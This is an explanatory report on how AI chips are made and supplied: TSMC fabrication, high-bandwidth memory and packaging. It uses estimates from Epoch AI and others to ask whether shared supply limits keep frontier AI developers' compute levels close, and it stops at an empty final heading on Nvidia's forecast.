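# Shared dependence on Nvidia, TSMC and high-bandwidth memory, and whether it keeps leading AI developers level

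## How an AI chip reaches an AI developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, to do research, train models and run them for users. Five have especially large amounts: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five depend on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips and calls them GPUs.

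Nvidia designs chips but has no factories of its own, so it pays a foundry to make them. *How microchips are made*, an explainer from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, calls this kind of company "fabless". The foundry for advanced chips is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI compute, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. The memory that sits beside the processor comes from only three firms, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and these chips need the same kinds of logic, memory and packaging.

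### The logic die

The logic die, a small rectangle of silicon, does the chip's calculations. TSMC makes many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by building up patterned layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects light through a mask that holds the pattern. According to ASML, the optics shrink the pattern onto the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Etching cuts the pattern into the film, and bombarding the silicon with ions adjusts how parts of it conduct. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each aligned with the others to within nanometers, and the process takes hundreds of steps.

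SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that a wafer spends about three months in the factory for TSMC's 5-nanometer process and much longer for the 3-nanometer process, which exposes it to extreme ultraviolet light 30 to 35 times. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use a TSMC process between those two. Google's seventh-generation chip and AMD's MI350 have already moved to 3 nanometers.

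Adding factories takes even longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and then one to two more years to reach full output, SemiWiki reported. A developer that wants more chips next year is therefore competing for the output of factories that already exist or are nearly finished.

### The memory

A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. Over 20 years, the computing power of GPUs rose 60,000-fold while the bandwidth of ordinary memory (DRAM) rose 100-fold, according to *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), from the news service of TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher. The industry uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to narrow this gap. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies wired together vertically through the silicon, so that thousands of connections can carry data at once.

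The newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, each running at 8 gigabits a second or more, for a total of about 2 terabytes a second. A module of DDR4, an older type of ordinary computer memory, transfers 25.6 gigabytes a second, about one-eightieth as much.

Making a stack starts with ordinary-looking DRAM wafers. According to a conference presentation by Hsu (2025), the maker etches vertical holes in the silicon, fills them with copper, adds wiring and solder bumps, glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down its back. The finished dies are 30 to 50 micrometers thick. The maker stacks four, eight or twelve of them on a base die that handles communication with the processor, and seals the stack with a molding compound. SK hynix melts all the bumps in one pass and fills the gaps afterwards. Samsung and Micron press each layer down with heat, which takes longer.

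HBM takes more than six months to make, from the start of the wafer to final packaging, according to 2024 TrendForce figures reported by TweakTown. That is one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers, and HBM's yields were also 20 to 30% lower. These difficulties help explain why so few firms make HBM. TrendForce projected that SK hynix would ship 59% of HBM in 2025, and Samsung and Micron about 20% each.

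HBM4 also makes memory makers more dependent on TSMC. Its base die needs a finer manufacturing process than memory makers usually use, so SK hynix turned to TSMC for help with HBM4, and Micron did the same for a later version, HBM4E. A buyer who switches from one memory maker to another may still depend on TSMC.

### Packaging

A process that TSMC calls CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", combines the logic die and the memory stacks into one working chip. According to TSMC's *CoWoS* page, processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet with very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the assembly to a circuit board. TSMC's silicon interposers go up to about 2,700 square millimeters. For bigger packages, the company embeds small silicon bridges in a molded sheet.

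TSMC has produced CoWoS in volume since 2012, but AI chips now use almost all the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging therefore limited AI chip production that year more than logic dies did.

Epoch AI also gives rough dates for each input. Logic dies draw on TSMC's wafer capacity about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment, and the packager must have the memory by then. For a chip that ships at the end of December, TSMC fabricates the die around early September and packages it around early November. If the memory takes six months to make, its maker has to start the wafers by about May.

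The inputs to these steps cannot replace one another, so a surplus of logic dies does not make up for a shortage of memory. Nvidia warns in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that a shortage of any one component can hold back sales of a whole system. The company has sometimes faced lead times of more than 12 months, and it has paid premiums and deposits and signed long-term agreements to secure supply.

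### From the package to a running data center

Packaged chips then go to contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, which Nvidia says assemble and test its final products. A common product of the Blackwell generation is a liquid-cooled cabinet with 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, which the buyer installs as a unit.

Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so the company on its invoice may not be the one that will use the chips. The eventual owners are more concentrated. Epoch AI concludes from Nvidia's statements to investors that roughly half of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, the very large data center owners known as hyperscalers. Several of them rent capacity to others.

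After a chip is sold, someone has to put it in a server, ship the server, and connect it to power, cooling and a network before it can do useful work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the deployment lag, the time between the seller booking the revenue and the chip running in a data center, is between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle estimate. There is little direct evidence. The best example is CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, which said in 2025 that installation took about three months and later cut that to weeks. Faults can lengthen the lag for the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's new cabinets reportedly delayed many installations for months, even where the buyer already had the equipment.

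Given that range, the chip that shipped at the end of December would go into use between mid-February and the end of June, nine months to more than a year after its memory wafers entered production.

When sales grow this fast, the lag greatly affects any count of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 16 million of those were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. A developer whose data centers are ready when the chips arrive can therefore have more working compute than a rival that bought the same number on the same day.

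Waiting for electricity can delay chips for much longer than installing them does. Nvidia says that expanding energy capacity for its customers takes years and involves regulatory, technical and construction obstacles.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Few frontier developers buy their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies. The other three belong to larger companies that own most of the chips they use.

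| Developer | Main source of compute | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Newer agreements with Amazon and Google |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | CoreWeave and SpaceX, from 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own chips | None of note |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's own chips | Rental contracts signed from 2025, including with CoreWeave and Google |
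| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's two Colossus data centers near Memphis | Some rented capacity, including from Oracle in 2024 |

A developer that rents chips is at least one step further from the factory than one that buys them. It rents from a cloud company, which orders from Nvidia, which orders from TSMC and the memory makers. Large renters still affect Nvidia's sales. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Rental contracts tend to be long, and five years is typical, so a developer usually keeps the chips it rents today as newer ones arrive.

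A developer with a rich parent company has to share chips with the parent's other businesses. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta needs large numbers of chips for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Neither company publishes its lab's share, but Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025 are that DeepMind had 46% of Google's running AI compute (range 32 to 67%) and Meta's lab had 52% of Meta's (range 33 to 81%). Google owned far more AI compute than OpenAI rented, but DeepMind may well have had no more than OpenAI did.

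Renting also makes it harder to say which chips count as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, on chips that OpenAI may be unable to reassign to research. Epoch AI excludes that capacity from OpenAI's total and estimates it at up to a quarter of what OpenAI itself rents.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in speed to compare by number alone, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI defines it by the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second (teraFLOP/s). Another chip's value in H100e is its rated speed divided by that number. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, comes to about 0.66 H100e. An Nvidia GB200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53.

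Developers disclose how much electric power they have more often than how many chips. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a figure that can be converted to H100 equivalents (H100e) using Epoch AI's method.

1. Decide what the 1,900 megawatts covers. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other building loads. After allowances for this doubt, for rounding and for errors in the figure, the middle estimate is 1,950 megawatts.
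2. Work out how much compute a megawatt supports. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts once its share of the server and other equipment is included, so a megawatt runs about 688 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts. A megawatt runs only about 478 of those, but they amount to roughly 1,210 H100e.
3. Estimate the mix. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, shifted by the deployment lag. The result is a blend of old and new that averages about 890 H100e per megawatt.

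Multiplying 1,950 by 890 gives about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips, since the same power would support about 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and about 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. Two developers with equal electricity can therefore have very different amounts of compute if one received its chips a generation later. A separate calculation, from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million, which lends the first figure some support.

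The unit measures rated arithmetic speed, so it does not reflect faster memory or better networking, and idle chips count the same as busy ones. It is still the most practical measure available for comparing developers that use different chips.

At TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, Wei said the company expected to fall short of demand for AI chips for years, and that the bottlenecks extended to much of its own supply chain, according to All About Industries. No developer can overcome a limit on world production by spending more, which is a reason to expect rivals to stay close together. But suppliers who cannot serve everyone have to choose whom to serve first, and developers differ in whom they rent computing from, who owns them and what contracts they hold. It is therefore unclear whether a shared shortage keeps them level.

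## Why a common supply limit might keep rival developers level, and how level they are

The case for expecting rivals to stay level rests on four claims.

1. Every frontier developer depends on the same limited supply of wafers, memory and packaging.
2. For a year or two, suppliers cannot raise their output much, whatever a customer offers to pay.
3. A developer that wants more chips than it already has on order must therefore take chips that would have gone to somebody else.
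4. That somebody is usually a rival developer with similar needs and similar money, which will pay just as much to keep them.

Long lead times for factories and memory support the first two claims, and the third follows from them. The fourth is the weakest, because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Even if all four claims are true, they only limit how fast the gap between developers can grow.

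### What a limit on the total does to a ratio

A developer's compute equals its compute share (its fraction of the world's total) multiplied by that total. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 was about 11% of the 16 million then running, assuming that chips take one quarter to go into use. To compare two developers, divide one product by the other:

A's compute ÷ B's compute = (A's share × total) ÷ (B's share × total) = A's share ÷ B's share

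A shortage doesn't by itself change the ratio of one developer's compute to another's. If it leaves the world with a fifth less compute than it would have had, and every developer's share stays the same, each developer has a fifth less. The ratio changes only when the shares change, which depends on who gets the new chips.

Suppose developer A has 1.2 units of compute, developer B has 1.0, and A gets 60% of whatever the two add. A starts with a lead of 1.20 times. If their combined stock triples in a year, from 2.2 units to 6.6, A ends with 3.84 and B with 2.76, and the lead grows to 1.39. If the combined stock grows by only half, to 3.3 units, A ends with 1.86 and B with 1.44, and the lead grows to 1.29. The lead grows less in the slower year because the chips already running make up more of the total, so the new chips change the ratio less.

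Slow growth in supply also protects a leader. If B gets 60% of the new chips instead, tripling the joint stock puts B ahead by a factor of 1.23, while increasing it by half barely brings B level. Slow growth delays changes in the lead in either direction, so it keeps developers level only if they started level. The delay is temporary, because if A keeps getting 60% of the new chips, its lead approaches 1.5 (60 divided by 40). After two years the lead would be 1.46 if the joint stock tripled each year, and 1.36 if it grew by half each year.

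AI chips are scarce, but the supply is growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. More recent figures are somewhat lower. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI considers the signs of a further slowdown statistically insignificant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

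If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too. About 60% of the stock at the end of each year will then have been added that year, and A's lead in the example would reach 1.37, almost as much as with a tripling. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, more than everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Supply has fallen short of demand, but it has grown so fast that new deliveries can change the developers' ranking despite the chips they already have.

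### Room to take chips from other users

The central estimates for the five developers at the end of 2025 total about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running. If chips take two quarters to go into use, only 12 million were running and the share is closer to half. A longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, since more of their parents' chips would have been waiting for installation. According to Epoch AI, likely users of the rest include smaller language model developers and companies running openly released models, as well as recommender systems, image and video generators, and work in biology and robotics.

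A developer can outbid these users without reducing its rivals' supply. If the 16 million figure is right, OpenAI could have doubled its compute by taking 11% of the world's total, all of it from the 62% that none of the five developers was using.

A successful developer can afford to pay more for a chip than most other users can. A data center campus under construction in Louisiana is due to give Anthropic 245 megawatts of usable compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites investor and analyst estimates that this capacity could bring in $1.3 billion or more a month if Anthropic used all of it to serve customers. Leasing the chips might cost roughly $200 million a month. This comparison makes the business look more profitable than it is, because Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training models in 2026 as on running them for customers. Even so, a company that earns far less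 from each chip would struggle to match Anthropic's offers.

Revenue has grown fast enough to support such bids. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Investors have also been willing to lend ahead of revenue. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's American data center plans, much of it arranged in early 2026 before the company's revenue jumped.

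Developers already seem to be outbidding other buyers for chips. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic's long-term capacity later fell short of demand, and it turned to $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's stock market filing. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026). A developer that needed chips quickly could still get them, but at a markedly higher price than under a multi-year contract.

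DeepMind and Meta's lab can also get more compute without bidding for it, if their parent companies move chips to them from other uses. Google had an estimated 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, about twice OpenAI's total, and DeepMind used a little under half of it. If Google gave DeepMind more, it would have less to sell through its cloud business or to use for its other products. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of the compute that a growing developer might want therefore belongs to these five companies, two of which have their own frontier labs.

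This room will run out if the leading developers keep growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration. Two developers start with 20% of the world's compute, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic had together at the end of 2025. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The same assumptions also determine how many of each year's new chips the pair would need:

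| Year | Pair's share of all compute at year's end | Share of that year's new chips it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year the pair would need more new chips than the industry makes. If all five developers grew this fast from a joint share of 38%, they would need every new chip by the third year. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, the pair would need 40% of new chips in the first year, 64% in the second and slightly more than all of them in the third. Counting from the end of 2025, developers would reach the limit in 2028 in the tighter cases and in 2031 in the loosest.

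In practice the developers' growth would slow earlier, because the remaining users would pay more to keep their chips. Quadrupling beyond that point would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) also projected that leading developers would use a growing part of the world's compute, with the largest two or three reaching a 15 to 20% share. Once few other users are left, one developer can raise its share only by lowering a rival's, which makes the fourth claim much stronger. The claim would still fail if one developer earned much more from each chip than the others.

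### How level the developers were

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over several years, so any comparison relies on estimates. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI describes running a model of each developer many times, with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities. These are the median results in thousands of H100e, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

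| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 3.1-fold |

By the central estimates, OpenAI had 1.84 times as much compute as Anthropic at the start of 2025 and 1.46 times as much at the end. Anthropic began the year with 35% of the two companies' combined compute and got 42% of what they added. This larger share removed much of OpenAI's lead because the combined total grew almost fivefold. If the total had grown by only 50%, with the same split of new chips, OpenAI would still have had 1.67 times as much compute as Anthropic.

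The gap between the largest and the smallest of the five widened over the same year. DeepMind had 2.07 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2024, and OpenAI had 2.74 times as much as SpaceXAI a year later. SpaceXAI accounts for all of this widening, because its compute grew only about as fast as the world total. Among the other four, the ratio of largest to smallest fell from 2.01 to 1.75.

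The five developers together grew 4.2-fold while the world total tripled, so they were already gaining share from other users. This is some evidence against the idea that shared scarcity holds everyone to the same pace. Anthropic grew nearly twice as much as SpaceXAI in one year, though both relied on the same chip and memory makers. Still, the largest developer finished with less than three times as much as the smallest.

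### How Epoch AI built the estimates, and how far they can be trusted

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two known data centers. Epoch AI counted about 276,000 H100e in Colossus 1 and 278,000 in the first phase of Colossus 2, largely from company statements. It then allowed for a one-in-three chance that some of the next phase was running, and added between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e for other sites and rented capacity. Epoch AI's announcement of the data, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), gives a slightly lower total of 615,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, which makes the widest gap 2.83 instead of 2.74.

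OpenAI's figures for both years come from its published power capacity. The cross-check against cloud spending agreed well for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 it gives 506,000 H100e, compared with 384,000 in the table. Epoch AI prefers the power method because spending is a total for the whole year, and converting it to a figure for one day in December takes more assumptions.

The 2025 estimate for Anthropic starts from an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI was presenting its larger compute to investors as an advantage, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a reason to choose a low number. Epoch AI allowed for a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumed that roughly half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia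 and Google chips, at about 977. This gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 sites provide a partial check. A campus in Indiana built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi that probably also served Anthropic had about 200,000. Together they would account for more than half of the estimate, before counting the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rented elsewhere.

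Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so it estimated the company's computing capacity from its spending. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending at a rate of $3.6 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour. At that price, the spending pays for about 209,000 H100e running continuously.

Spending and power both suggest that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, but the change of method makes it hard to say by how much. Applying the spending method to both companies at the end of 2024 gives OpenAI 2.4 times as much compute as Anthropic, which makes the fall to 1.46 look even steeper. Yet the ratio of their annual cloud spending fell much less, from a reported 2.7 in 2024 ($6.8 billion for OpenAI against $2.5 billion for Anthropic) to 2.4 in 2025 ($16.3 billion against $6.8 billion). Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in 2025 or paid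 less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or the two companies may have counted costs differently.

The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are the weakest, because they depend on how the parent companies divide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 69% of that capacity running. It then assumed that DeepMind used 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, for an overall share of 46%.

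There is only indirect evidence for these percentages. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI's whole research budget was about $19 billion. DeepMind pays much less for each unit of compute, since it uses mostly Google's own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so it could have had more research compute than OpenAI on a smaller budget. But Google also needs AI chips for its large advertising business and many other products. Epoch AI had even less evidence for 2024, and it calls its range of 25 to 75% for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess".

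The total for Meta is also an estimate, because Nvidia does not disclose how much each hyperscaler buys. Epoch AI divided the hyperscalers' purchases using figures from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then compared the results with the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking share of its budget on Nvidia chips during a rapid AI expansion. The frontier lab's share of Meta's chips, about half, is based largely on outside estimates. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the GPUs added that year to the lab.

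The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have led in 2025. If DeepMind was at the top of its range and SpaceXAI at the bottom of its own, DeepMind had four times as much compute, and the five developers were much less level than the central estimates imply. Epoch AI is more confident that SpaceXAI was fifth and that OpenAI had well over Anthropic's total, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

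A developer's total compute may also differ from its research compute. OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute, or roughly 900,000 H100e, into research and training, and used the rest to serve customers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepMind's research compute was on the order of 1 million H100e. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so its gap with OpenAI was probably smaller in research compute than in total compute.

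### Changes during 2026

Anthropic kept closing in on OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion over the whole year.

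Spending exaggerates how much Anthropic has caught up if it paid more for each chip, as it did for its short-term capacity, so electric power is a better guide. Parekh reports a projection by Measured AI, a newsletter on data center construction, that Anthropic's capacity would rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI collected in May put both Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If these forecasts are right, OpenAI's capacity will fall from about 1.4 times Anthropic's to at most 1.2 times, and its lead may disappear.

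SpaceXAI also grew quickly, to around 1.1 million H100e by the middle of 2026, even after its parent rented one of its data centers to Anthropic. No comparable 2026 estimates exist for DeepMind or Meta's lab, so it is unclear whether the five have become more level.

These totals also understate how much the age of a developer's chips matters. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute grew only 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). Newer chips run agents better than their H100e rating implies, so a developer that gets them early can have an advantage over a rival with the same H100e total.

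## The high-bandwidth memory shortage

Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By late 2026 the three companies that make it had reportedly sold all their expected 2027 output. A developer can't avoid this shortage by switching to another kind of chip, so if a shared supply limit keeps rivals level, memory is a good place to look for the effect.

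### Why HBM takes up so much of the industry's capacity

Memory makers cut HBM dies from the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM, but they get far fewer usable bits from each wafer. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could reach nearly four with HBM4. HBM needs more wafer capacity partly because its vertical connections take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, about 89% of the stacks would work.

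The same analysis implies that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Meeting that demand would take about 22% of the industry's DRAM wafers if HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM, and about 28% if it needs four times as much.

Each generation of AI chips also carries more HBM than the last, so a designer would need much more memory even if it sold no more chips than the year before. The chips that run a model have to hold its parameters in memory, along with working data for every conversation in progress, so designers add memory as models grow and take on longer tasks. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia's Rubin to carry 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four times as much as Rubin. AMD planned a 50% increase between its MI350 and MI400 chips. Google and Amazon were moving from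 stacks of eight dies to stacks of twelve.

Designers also want faster memory. Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits a second from each of HBM4's data connections, well above the generation's initial 8. Memory makers struggled to reach that speed without discarding too many parts, and in early 2026 Micron was further behind than SK hynix and Samsung.

### Why output rises slowly

Memory makers entered the AI boom with too few factories. According to Lockwood's notes on the memory and storage shortages, they had declined to build new ones after a glut of DRAM during the pandemic. By 2026 they were short of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space that must be built before machines can be installed.

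SK hynix expected its newest factory, M15X in the South Korean city of Cheongju, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The first factory at its next site, Yongin, was due to start production in 2027. The company planned to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, but it was guarding against another glut. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that the company would build the shells of new factories early, open the cleanrooms in phases and install machines only as demand required.

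This caution persists despite high profits. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), or 80% of its revenue, in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). It planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year. In most industries a margin like that would quickly attract new production, but construction times and producers' experience of past gluts slow the response here.

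New factories will also add less memory than their size suggests. SK hynix's managers warned investors in October 2026 that more factories do not automatically increase supply, since HBM takes more processing and finer circuits no longer raise output per wafer as much as before. Samsung made a similar point about the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, which have larger dies and need more metal wiring. SK hynix expected the DRAM demand the industry could meet to grow by about 25% in 2027, while cloud companies' capital spending grew by more than 60%, as 董 reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026).

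Makers could move wafers from phone and computer memory to HBM instead. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free bits equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. But a wafer yields only about a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would meet roughly a quarter of that demand. They thought a fall of 10 to 15% was more likely. With a 10% fall, the freed wafers would meet about a tenth of demand.

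### From annual contracts to five-year agreements

Memory makers usually agree on HBM volumes and prices with large customers about a year ahead. They sell ordinary DRAM on shorter contracts, and some of it is sold on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery. Large HBM customers therefore know early how much they will get, but a late buyer may find none left.

SK hynix has sold all the HBM it can make since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily. In October 2025 the company said it had finished negotiating 2026 HBM supply with its major customers and expected supply to stay tight even in 2027 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025).

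Ordinary DRAM then became scarce too, partly because HBM was taking up the wafers. Ordinary DRAM prices rose so fast in early 2026 that makers' margins on it approached or even exceeded those on the HBM they had already contracted to sell. Customers with HBM contracts were paying less than makers could have earned by using the same wafers for something else. The contracts protected these customers for the year, but also gave makers a reason to prefer ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues predicted that buyers wanting more HBM would have to pay more in the 2027 negotiations.

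Buyers did pay more for HBM. SK hynix said in October 2026 that the prices it had agreed for 2027 would significantly narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, 2026). Samsung said it had sold all its 2027 HBM at the prices it was aiming for and was still receiving requests for more (권, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, 2026).

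Reports that 2027 supply had run out appeared in August 2026. TweakTown's *Memory capacity for all of 2027 has reportedly been booked and sold* relays a story from the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, which cited unnamed industry insiders. They said that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for the year, and that some large AI companies were "begging" for supply. The timing is plausible because buyers usually secure the next year's memory in July and August. Samsung and SK hynix confirmed in October that their 2027 HBM was fully allocated. The evidence for Micron is weaker, since it rests on the insiders' account.

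By then the two Korean companies were also signing agreements that lasted much longer than a year:

| | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term agreements signed | 14 major customers | 10 major customers, with 10 more in talks |
| Share of capacity | More than 50% in 2027 and 2028 | Target of 60 to 70% in 2030 |
| Expected end of the shortage | Not before 2030 | Not before the end of 2028 |

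SK hynix's agreements usually run for five years, and some customers asked for longer terms. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to ensure that they place the orders they plan. Buyers therefore have more certainty about quantity than about price.

SK hynix also said that it had "effectively sold out" its DRAM and HBM through 2029. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it counts demand still under discussion as well as contracted volumes. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, separates the two and reports that the company intends to keep long-term agreements at roughly half of its capacity, leaving the rest to follow the market. In late 2026 a buyer could therefore still compete for memory to be made in 2028, although it was too late to do so for 2027 HBM.

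Some customers also planned to stretch their memory supply by using stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. Twenty-four dies make two twelve-layer stacks or three eight-layer stacks, so the same dies can equip more chips, each with less memory. SK hynix called this a sign of how far demand exceeded supply, and said that denser dies in HBM4E would make up for much of the lost capacity. 董 notes media reports that Nvidia had mixed in eight-layer stacks and lowered its speed requirement for HBM4. A fixed supply of memory therefore doesn't strictly fix the number of AI chips, although chips with less memory are worse at running large models.

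### Nvidia's supply-constrained forecast

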